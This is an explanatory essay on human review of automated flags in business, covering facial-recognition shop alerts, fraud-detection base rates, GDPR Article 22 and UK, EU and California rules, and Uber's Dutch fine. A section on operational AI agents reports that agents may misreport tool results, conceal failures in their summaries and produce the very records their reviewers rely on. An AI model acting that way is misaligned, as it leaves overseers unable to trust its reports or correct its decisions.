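# Human review of AI flags, decisions and performance figures in business: what it requires and where it is missing

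## How an automated flag becomes a decision, and what a person can review

Human review of automated decisions means that a person checks a computer system's output about somebody before, while or after a business acts on it. Banks use such systems to find fraud, and shops use them to recognise people they have banned. Health insurers use them to help decide which care to pay for, ride-hailing companies to help rate drivers, and social networks to help find accounts that break their rules. Most of these systems produce a flag, which marks a person, account or transaction as suspect or below standard. The flagged party is the person or firm that the flag is about. Someone can lose a job or a bank account because of a wrong flag, so lawmakers, regulators and companies often promise that a person will look at it.

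A promise of human review can mean very little. Review is meaningful only when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and any of the four may be missing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace this worry to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

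### From data to appeal

When a supermarket uses facial recognition, most of the steps from data to decision can happen within minutes. The shop keeps a watchlist of photographs of people whom staff have reported for theft or violence, and a camera photographs everyone who comes in. Software compares each face with the watchlist and computes a score for how alike the two images are. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system raises a flag. When the New Zealand chain Foodstuffs North Island tested the technology in 25 shops in 2024, it began with a threshold of 90 per cent likelihood of a match and later raised it to 92.5 per cent, according to the country's Office of the Privacy Commissioner. The Office held an inquiry into the trial and found it lawful.

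The flag is an alert to staff. In the Foodstuffs trial, two trained employees were supposed to verify each one. The next step is the action, which may be a request to leave, a refused sale, or nothing. Notice follows, and consists of whatever the flagged party learns about the flag and the reason for it. The last step is the appeal, a request that someone with authority look again.

Errors can enter at any of these points, and they all feel the same to the shopper. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog essay, describes the case of Byron Long, aged 66. Staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told him in April 2025 that he had stolen £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. CCTV confirmed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats, and B&M apologised. If that account is right, the error was in the shop's record of what he had done, so a sharper camera or a higher threshold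 would not have prevented it.

Matt Arnold's case went wrong at a later stage. In August 2026 two managers at a Sainsbury's in south London refused to serve him and told him to leave. Asian Trader's *Sainsbury's pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged* reports explanations from Sainsbury's and Facewatch, which supplies the system. Facewatch said that it had sent a correct alert and that the shop had mishandled it. Sainsbury's also blamed human error, and added that a trained manager reviews every match. By the companies' own accounts, then, the mistake happened during the human review that was meant to prevent it.

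*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A similarity score is a prediction. When it appears on a manager's phone, it works as a recommendation. By the time someone asks the customer to leave, the shop is executing a decision that perhaps nobody consciously made.

### In the loop, on the loop and afterwards

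A person can review decisions at several points along this chain. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch. One way to tell them apart is to check whether decisions still take effect while the reviewer is away, since with a gate they wait for approval.

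A person can also review decisions afterwards by reading logs, samples and monthly totals. Baum and Laux class this as a delayed form of on-the-loop review. What the reviewer finds can change future decisions, through a new threshold or a retrained model, but the decision already taken has had its effect. On their definition, review counts as real-time if the reviewer can still stop the decision, even hours later. For example, a bank might hold a day's account closures overnight and have someone read them before they go out. Baum and Laux add a position that comes before any decision, in which a person sets limits on what the system may do and revises them based on how it behaves.

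Baum and Laux argue that the gate is often not the strongest of these protections, despite how it sounds, because someone who must click "approve" for the process to continue becomes part of that process and loses the distance that oversight needs. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) likewise concludes that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, or formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence. It adds that researchers repeatedly find that in-the-loop review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or when the machine's output reads fluently.

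A supervisor who watches a dashboard can reduce the overall harm a system does without ever opening the file of a particular person it has harmed. Only a gate, where someone reviews each decision before it takes effect, guarantees that a person looks at that file, even if the review is poor. Baum and Laux recommend layers, with one person reviewing individual decisions and someone independent reviewing the patterns. For a business that flags large numbers of people, this seems the sensible reading of their argument.

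### The flag, the process and the metrics

A reviewer can examine three things: the single flag, the process that produced it (data, rule and threshold), and the decision metrics. A decision metric is a number used to decide about someone, such as a rating or a lateness count, or to judge the deciding system, such as its error rate.

In an invented example, a parcel company flags any courier who delivers more than 10 per cent of parcels late. A manager reviews one flag and counts 36 late parcels out of 300, so the flag is correct under the rule. But the company starts timing each delivery when the warehouse prints the label, so loading delays count against the courier. A manager who checks only the arithmetic will not discover this. Even if the company corrects the timing and the process is sound, the next flag can still be wrong because two couriers swapped vans and one's round was logged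 under the other's name.

The company flagged 200 couriers, eight appealed and four won, so it reports a quarterly error rate of only 2 per cent. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, is 50 per cent. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but neither measures how many of the 192 couriers who did not appeal were flagged correctly. The overturn rate can also overstate the errors. If only couriers with very strong cases appeal, half of the appeals may succeed even though most of the flags were right.

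The override rate, the share of machine outputs that reviewers change, has the same weakness. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, notes that a rate near zero may mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers rely on it too much. To find out which, someone has to check a sample of individual cases and establish the right answers independently. Normal readings on a technical dashboard don't settle the question either. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) points out that a model can get worse as the data around it change while the usual operational readings, such as processor and memory use, stay normal.

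### Why most flags for rare events are wrong

A false positive is a flag on a party that did nothing to deserve it. In the spam filter example in Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a false positive is a legitimate email sent to the spam folder, and a false negative is a spam email that reaches the inbox. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, or true positives divided by all flags.

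Suppose a payment company has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 (0.1 per cent) are fraudulent. Its system catches 99 per cent of the fraudulent accounts, which is 990, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 honest ones, which is 9,990. Of the 10,980 flags, 990 are right, so precision is 9 per cent. At five minutes each, reviewing the flags takes 915 hours, or about 23 forty-hour weeks, and more than 830 of those hours are spent on honest customers.

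The cause is the base rate, the share of the whole population that is actually guilty. Honest accounts outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate among the honest produces more flags than a near-perfect catch rate among the frauds. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula, in which p is the base rate, TPR the share of guilty cases that the system flags and FPR the share of innocent ones:

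Precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

When p is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Overall accuracy does not show this. The system in the example classifies 99 per cent of accounts correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.9 per cent. People often confuse the chance that an innocent person is flagged, here 1 per cent, with the chance that a flagged person is innocent, here 91 per cent. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) stresses that anyone who has to act on a flag needs the second figure.

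Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives and increase false negatives, as Google explains in its teaching material. The size of the trade-off depends on the system. The table uses the same million accounts as the example above. The row for the original setting repeats that example, and the rates used for the other rows are invented to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Fraud caught | Honest accounts flagged | Total flags | Precision | Review time | Fraud missed |
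| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | 999 | 49,950 | 50,949 | 2% | 4,246 hours | 1 |
| Original | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 | 9% | 915 hours | 10 |
| Higher | 900 | 999 | 1,899 | 47% | 158 hours | 100 |
| Higher still | 700 | 100 | 800 | 88% | 67 hours | 300 |

Moving from the original setting to the next one up lets 90 more frauds through but avoids wrongly flagging 8,991 honest customers. A company that stays at the original setting therefore accepts about 100 wrongly flagged customers for each additional fraud it catches. That may be defensible if a flag leads to a text message, but much less so if it leads to a frozen account. This is a policy choice that the clerk who reviews flags one by one never sees.

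*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about predicting violent re-offending, calculates how selective a flag has to be. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the share of guilty cases that a system flags divided by the share of innocent cases it flags. In the example, that is 99 divided by 1. Before any flag, the odds that an account is fraudulent are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by 99, which raises them to about 1 to 10. For half of the flags to be right, the ratio would have to be 999. This limit follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to human judgement as well as software.

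A reviewer who is right nine times out of ten, about the guilty and the innocent alike, would uphold 891 of the 990 correct flags. She would clear 8,991 of the 9,990 wrong ones and uphold the other 999, so more than half of the flags she upheld would be false. Even that result assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. If she sees only the fields that the software scored, an honest account that the software wrongly flagged will probably look fraudulent to her too, even without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

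In the Foodstuffs trial, matches were so rare that a very low error rate per scan still left a large share of alerts unconfirmed. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, the system made nearly 226 million face scans, counting repeat visits, and raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. That leaves about one unconfirmed alert for every 423,000 scans, or about three in every ten alerts.

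The number of shoppers harmed by this is harder to establish. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre records that staff approached nine people after a misidentification and asked two of them to leave. The press reported an estimate of up to 13 failed checks. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Mary Sagen, a critic of the technology, uses the regulator's full report to add 104 cases in which the shops' notes were too poor to tell what had happened. She treats all 117 as potential failures. That is surely too high as a count of errors but fair as an upper limit, and it means that checks failed on anything from under 1 per cent to nearly 7 per cent of the alerts. Better notes would have narrowed that range, which better software could not have done.

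The same caution applies to Sainsbury's statement to Asian Trader that Facewatch has "a 99.98 per cent accuracy rate". The company did not say there what the percentage measures. It could be the share of alerts that are correct, or the share of scanned faces that the system handles correctly, which would be a much weaker claim. The second reading would leave 200 errors in every million scans, and the share of alerts that are wrong would depend on how many banned people walk in.

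### What an operational AI agent adds

In the examples so far, software has produced a score and people have done the rest. An operational AI agent is an AI system that runs part of a business by keeping records, applying rules and taking actions over days or months. An agent in charge of the sellers on an online marketplace may write the rule on late dispatch, log the dispatches, judge that a seller has broken the rule, suspend the account and draft the reply to the complaint. A suspicious manager at the parcel company could compare the courier's log with the warehouse's, but here the agent may have produced the rule, the record and the judgment. The manager asked to approve the suspension reads a summary that the agent also wrote.

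Mitchell and colleagues explain why this is hard to supervise. Earlier systems gave the overseer a single output to check. An agent takes many steps, faster than anyone can meaningfully follow, and asks for permission so often that users stop checking what they approve. It may also misreport what a tool returned, or describe its work in a way that conceals a failure. Their position paper relies on other people's studies, many of them about programmers working with coding agents, so how far it carries over to a suspended seller is partly a guess. Regardless of those studies, a reviewer who has only the agent's record cannot verify that the record is accurate.

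One remedy is evidence that the agent did not produce, such as the carrier's scan, the payment processor's ledger or a call to the seller. Links to such evidence are not yet common. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of responsible AI in working systems and found that the available tools rarely connect live monitoring, the history of the data and the people accountable. The other remedy is to set limits beforehand, for instance by letting the agent propose a suspension but never carry one out. Baum and Laux suggest that such limits may still work where an agent acts too fast and at too large a scale for people to monitor.

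### What the flagged party knows

The easiest independent evidence to get usually comes from the person flagged. A hearing, in the broad sense, is any step at which the flagged party learns of the case and can respond to someone able to change the outcome. TechRadar's *'Shaking from head to toe'*, a report from October 2026, describes a woman who was made to leave a Budgens shop for supposedly taking "loads of meat" the week before. She had not been there for months. Reviewing the alert alone would not have revealed that, but asking her might have. Arnold had scanned his groceries and his loyalty card before the managers arrived, and he told the BBC that shoplifters do not behave that way.

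The flagged party can also explain facts that nobody disputes. Twelve transfers to a new recipient in one night look like theft until the customer produces a wedding caterer's invoice. Often it takes someone affected by a rule to notice that the rule itself is wrong, as with the couriers and the loading dock. A second look can do better than the first because the flagged party's answer adds information that was not in the score.

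Fraudsters may lie when questioned, and a warning gives them time to move the money. That is a reason to freeze a payment first and ask questions afterwards, provided someone does ask and the freeze is easy to undo. It is a weaker reason to close an account permanently without asking.

When hearings fail, the business's own figures tend to improve, since a customer who cannot answer never becomes a successful appeal. They fail in several ways:

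- The business gives no notice. The flagged party notices only the effect, perhaps fewer offers of work or a payment that never arrives, and may not suspect a flag at all.
- It gives notice without a reason. Staff at another Sainsbury's told Warren Rajah to leave and, according to Asian Trader, gave him no proper explanation. A person can deny having been in a shop on Tuesday, but there is no way to rebut an unspecified concern.
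- There is no channel, or it leads to someone who cannot decide. The shop directed Rajah to Facewatch, which asked him for a photograph of himself and of his passport. He was on no list, as SmarterArticles reports; the shop's staff had approached the wrong man.
- A machine is at the other end. If the software that hears the appeal has the same data and the same rule as the software that raised the flag, it will tend to repeat the answer.
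- The law requires secrecy. Rules against money laundering in many countries forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, so the employee who knows the reason may not give it, and here the bank cannot repair the hearing by its own decision.

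## What laws and regulators count as real human review

European law gives many flagged parties the right to respond and to have a person review the decision. These rights usually depend on how the company reached its decision, and they may not apply if a person was genuinely involved before it took effect. Courts and regulators have therefore had to decide what counts as genuine involvement.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

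The central rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using someone's data to evaluate or predict things about them. An online loan refusal has a significant enough effect to qualify, and a dismissal or a closed bank account can too, but a film recommendation normally does not.

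Although the text is worded as a right, the EU Court of Justice reads it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, a law firm's note, lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If a law permits the decision, that law must contain its own safeguards, which may differ from these. For example, money-laundering law can limit what a customer may learn.

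Article 22 protects only natural persons, so a flagged company has no rights under it. Sellers on online marketplaces have relied instead on a 2019 EU regulation known as P2B, which requires platforms to give reasons for a suspension and requires most of them to run a complaints system. The European Commission has proposed repealing P2B.

The right to human intervention also depends on the flagged person asking for it. A Dutch survey found that nearly two in five people did not know they had this right. A company that handles every request correctly will therefore still miss many of the people it has wronged.

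The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Articles 22A to 22D, a company may make solely automated decisions on most legal grounds, as long as it then tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The government describes the new framework as more permissive, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision making*. *Human review*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, confirms that the Act's data protection provisions are all in force.

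### How a reviewer can cost the flagged party a hearing

The EU and UK rules apply only when no person is meaningfully involved in the decision. A company that meaningfully involves a person therefore doesn't have to offer the safeguards the rules require for automated decisions.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement happens while the company is deciding, and takes the decision outside the ADM rules. Human intervention happens after an automated decision, when the affected person asks for it.

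The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee who has been late a set number of times. An HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, so the employee has no right under Articles 22A to 22D to make representations about the warning or to contest it, though employment law may give her one. But if the clock runs fast, or her supervisor had agreed to a later start, the manager can review the data conscientiously and never find out. The parcel company's couriers had the same problem with the loading dock. The example doesn't mention asking the employee for an explanation, but one could read the ICO more strictly, since it also expects reviewers to consider the relevant factors and her explanation is arguably one of them.

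Companies also misjudge whether their decisions count as solely automated. When the ICO examined automated recruitment, most employers said their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence suggested otherwise. In its case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review them all, but she reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated.

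So a single recruitment round can contain both kinds of decision, and the candidates who most need a careful reading are the least likely to get one. The employer has to either give every candidate real review or give the rejected ones the safeguards. The report also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

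### When a score is already a decision

Often one company computes a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had turned down an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA for the information behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

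The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank would owe one but not know how the score was produced, and the agency that did know would not have to explain it under these rules.

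This is awkward for any company that sells flags, because its legal position depends on what its customers do with them. A fraud-scoring firm would want evidence that its clients weigh other facts and sometimes depart from the score. The obvious evidence is how often clients override the score, but a low rate would prove little either way. The Court did not define "strongly". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle data. Its paper *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) suggests the cautious approach of treating a system as if it were acting alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

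The ruling's effect on a flag that only triggers a closer look is less clear. The Dutch government faced this question over software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for checking. It asked the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which replied in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). A member of parliament later asked whether the Court's reading was stricter than the authority's, and the government took up the question in a letter, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (Tweede Kamer, 2025). A business might reasonably assume that a flag is not yet a decision if the check is quick and the customer notices nothing. A flag that freezes the customer's account during the check is different, and the ICO's draft gives an automated freeze as an example of what can be a significant decision.

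The same draft may exempt very simple systems. It says that a decision involves some evaluation of personal information, and that a system applying a rule a human has already set may not be making a decision. Its example is a shop that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. A parcel company could similarly argue that management made the decision when it set the 10 per cent lateness limit, and that the software only counts. The bluntest rules would then escape the safeguards, which would be a strange result. It would also be hard to reconcile with the ICO's example of the late employee, where the human review would hardly matter if a fixed count of late arrivals were not a decision. The final guidance ought to settle whether applying a preset rule counts as a decision.

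### What the company has to explain

The Court addressed explanations of automated decisions in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because her credit was too weak according to an automated assessment. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the parties disagreed about what that meant.

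The Court held that the company must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a technical description of every step is not enough. It may be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the protected information to the regulator or court, which then weighs her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

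Suppose the parcel company tells the flagged courier that he would have stayed within the limit with six fewer late parcels. That is clear and true, and he can check the count, but he can't learn from it that the company starts timing a delivery when the warehouse prints the label. To challenge the process, he also needs to know how the company measures lateness, so the Court's reference to the procedure actually applied matters more than the suggestion about changed data.

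The Dutch authority's draft guidelines on explanation, which Hogan Lovells summarises, describe two kinds. A general explanation covers how the process works and which kinds of data it uses, and a specific one covers the individual case. In the authority's view, the purpose is to let people check that the data are lawful and accurate, and then use their other rights.

The ICO's draft likewise says that repeating the privacy notice is not enough. A refused borrower might need to know which data the lender used, what period they covered and which risk factors the system identified. To meet this standard, a company would have to show an audit trail for the individual decision, including the main points where the outcome could have been different. When it announces the decision, the company must also tell the person how to challenge it. The company then has one month to act on a challenge and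 can take two more if the case is complex, so someone with a frozen account could wait three months.

### What a reviewer needs, and how a company could prove it

Three regulators have described in some detail what a reviewer needs, but none of their texts has the force of law by itself. The EDPS says that its paper offers no legal interpretation. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that the Dutch authority consulted on a draft in March 2025, that respondents asked it to clarify the document's legal status, and that it published its final guidance on 23 July 2025.

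The ICO published its draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the older version stays available until the new one is final, and a statutory code of practice will follow. Even so, a company under investigation should expect the ICO to start from its own guidance.

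All three want the review to come early enough to affect the outcome. The ICO counts human involvement only if it comes before the company applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. It must also happen in every case. Spot checks don't qualify because no human is involved in the unchecked decisions, and designing the system beforehand doesn't count either. A company would need a time-stamped record for each case showing that the review came before the decision took effect. The EDPS accepts that organisations with very large volumes of decisions may have to review samples, but warns that the harm may be done before anyone finds it.

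#### Information

Reviewers need more information than the algorithm's score. Under the final Dutch guidance, assessors should consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. When an affected person challenges a decision, the ICO wants the reviewer to have the original facts and any evidence that person supplies. A company could show what information the reviewer had by saving what was on her screen and noting any sources she consulted outside the system.

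An operational AI agent makes real human review harder, because the reviewer may have only the agent's own summary to read. The ICO has not yet published rules specific to agents, but it opened a call for evidence that closed on 20 November 2026. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, quotes an ICO director saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

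Explanations of the model's reasoning can help, though the EDPS is wary of them. These explanations tend to describe how the system handles routine cases and may reveal little about unusual ones, where the reviewer is most needed. A fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

#### Time

The Dutch guidance calls for manageable workloads, and the ICO's *Human review* asks for a caseload that allows appropriate time. Neither gives a number, and a sensible one would depend on the decision. A company can show how many cases each reviewer handles and how long each case stays open. Suppose the payment company from the earlier example raises its 10,980 flags every month and employs two full-time reviewers. Together they have about 320 hours a month, or 1 minute and 45 seconds per flag. That might be enough to confirm that a card number is on a list of stolen cards, but it would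 not be enough to phone a customer.

#### Competence

The EDPS wants training to include real examples of the system's failures, because research suggests that seeing failures reduces automation bias. The ICO expects reviewers to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks. Staff also need to know which errors matter most in their work. In banking that may be a legitimate payment being blocked, while in cancer screening it is more likely to be a missed tumour. A certificate of attendance is weak evidence that reviewers have learned this, so a company could keep the training material and test whether they can recognise a typical failure.

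#### Authority

The power to override a system isn't enough if reviewers are afraid to use it. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help each person got. It had human review on paper, because advisers could change the classification, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Evidence of real authority would include the written mandate, cases in which reviewers used it, and what happened to those reviewers afterwards. The ICO also wants reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and asks companies to log every override with the reason for it.

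#### Motive

The EDPS treats a reviewer's intentions as a separate condition, in addition to information, time, competence and authority. It draws on Sterz and colleagues, who study human oversight and argue that an overseer needs "fitting intentions", meaning that she is actually trying to prevent harm. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Management set targets that rewarded staff for the number of notices they sent, and many sent them without a proper check. A company could disclose what it pays and promotes its reviewers for. If a reviewer's bonus depends on cases closed per hour, an investigator has reason to doubt the rest of the company's paperwork.

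#### Monitoring the reviewers

The Dutch guidance asks for monitoring through measures such as override rates. The ICO adds that if reviewers regularly reverse decisions that people challenge, the system may be faulty. It also suggests mystery-shopping exercises, in which the company gives reviewers deliberately misleading information. This resembles a seeded case, which has a known right answer and goes into the queue to test reviewers. Seeded cases are probably the best evidence of real review a company can offer, because they measure whether a reviewer notices an error, while a log only records that she made a choice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

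### California, the AI Act and platform work

California's rules for automated decision-making technology apply to businesses from 1 January 2027. They cover significant decisions about financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare, so they would generally not cover a ban from a social network. As in Europe, human involvement can exempt a decision from the rules. In California, the person involved must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

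Where no such person is involved, people can generally opt out of having the technology used to decide about them. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it provides a human appeal. It must explain how to appeal and let people submit supporting information, and the reviewer must consider that information and be able to overturn the decision. Some decisions about admissions, hiring, work allocation and pay have separate exceptions.

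The choice between opt-out and appeal matters to someone facing dismissal because an opt-out can prevent the automated decision, while an appeal comes after it. Businesses will often prefer to offer an appeal, since people have to learn about it and use it, and most probably won't. But California requires the business to listen to those who do appeal.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include recruitment, worker management and credit scoring, but the credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so these requirements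 would not cover many of the flags discussed so far.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to review each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for public authorities. Foodstuffs promised a similar check in its New Zealand shops. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to a fresh review. Unlike Article 22, it applies even if a person made the final decision with the system's help.

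The Platform Work Directive goes furthest. It covers people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers, whether or not they are employees. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any decision that does equivalent harm. The platform must have enough overseers with the authority to override the system, and it may not dismiss or punish them for using that authority, a protection that addresses the Polish problem. The platform must also evaluate how its automated systems affect workers at least every two years, with the workers' representatives taking part.

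Article 11 lets workers contest decisions that an automated system took or supported, even when a person made the final decision. The worker can ask for an explanation and discuss the facts with a contact person. For the most serious decisions, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform must send a properly reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

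Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. A directive binds states, so a worker in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce Articles 10 and 11 against a private company.

| Rule | Who reviews | Before or after the effect | Reviewer's power | Is the affected person heard? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 (contract or consent) | Someone at the company | After, on request | Change the decision | Yes |
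| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Someone at the company | After, on request | Change the decision | Yes |
| Meaningful involvement that avoids either of these rules | A staff member, in every case | Before | Change the decision | Not under these rules |
| California, human appeal | A reviewer the business appoints | After, on appeal | Overturn the decision | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | An overseer the company assigns | While the system runs; before action on a biometric match | Disregard, override or stop the system | No, but there is a right to an explanation |
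| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | A human decision-maker | Before a suspension or dismissal | Take the decision | Not necessarily |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The platform | After, on request | Correct the decision; otherwise the platform pays compensation | Yes |

Few of these rules require a company, such as a marketplace or bank, to hear from the person affected before its decision takes effect.

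### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the AI Act and several other laws to reduce the burden on business. The AI Act changes have moved much faster than the others.

High-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed to postpone them for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, until December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in May 2026. The member states' ambassadors approved it on 13 May, with a vote in Parliament planned for June and formal adoption by the Council to follow, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). On that timetable, the delay would have become law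 before the duties began. The Commission did not propose to delay the chapter containing Article 86, but that article relies on a definition of high risk in the chapter it did propose to delay, so the date from which people can use Article 86 is debatable.

The Commission wanted to replace the Article 22 right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It also wanted automation to be able to count as "necessary for a contract" even when a person could have made the decision. At present, a lender has difficulty arguing that automation is necessary if its staff could assess the application themselves. People would have kept the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. In practice, more decisions would have started without a person, with review afterwards for those who asked. This is close to what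 the UK has already done.

Member states resisted the proposed rewrite of Article 22, and a draft Council compromise had dropped it by early 2026, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* does not list Article 22 among the position's main changes to the GDPR. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), though the German objections it describes concern cookies. Negotiations can start only after Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027. The original Article 22 applies until the negotiations finish.

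Supporters of the package argue mainly from cost and legal certainty. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers the whole package, so little can be inferred from it about Article 22. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the reform has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the Council is giving more power of interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. This objection has some merit, because a company that wants to know what "draws strongly" or "meaningful" requires has to piece the answer together from court rulings, drafts and papers that are explicitly not legally binding.

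Opponents reply that the uncertainty is a reason to clarify the safeguard rather than weaken it. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key protections against harmful automated decisions and still sees serious risks in what remains of the package. Trade unions also worry about evidence. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used the GDPR's right of access to obtain their data and defend their rights at work. A driver who cannot get the records behind a flag has little evidence to show a reviewer, however much authority the reviewer has.

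## Uber's automatic deactivation of drivers

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it was fining Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine so far under Article 22. It had found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts with no person involved. Uber disputes part of this and has appealed. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the Dutch investigation eventually resulted from work by PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, which helped French Uber drivers seek information about the algorithmic decisions that affected their work.

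### What set off a deactivation

According to PPC Land, Uber's software tracked driving behaviour and passengers' ratings, and could deactivate a driver's account because of either. When it suspected fraud, it deactivated the account temporarily. In two examples given by Sterling, the software concluded that a driver had taken an unnecessary detour to increase the fare, or had accepted a trip without intending to complete it. The software also deactivated accounts temporarily when drivers' ratings fell too low, and permanently if they stayed low. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection regulator, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

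Both fraud examples depend on what the driver intended. Location data can show that a car left the shortest route, but probably not that the passenger asked to stop at a cash machine.

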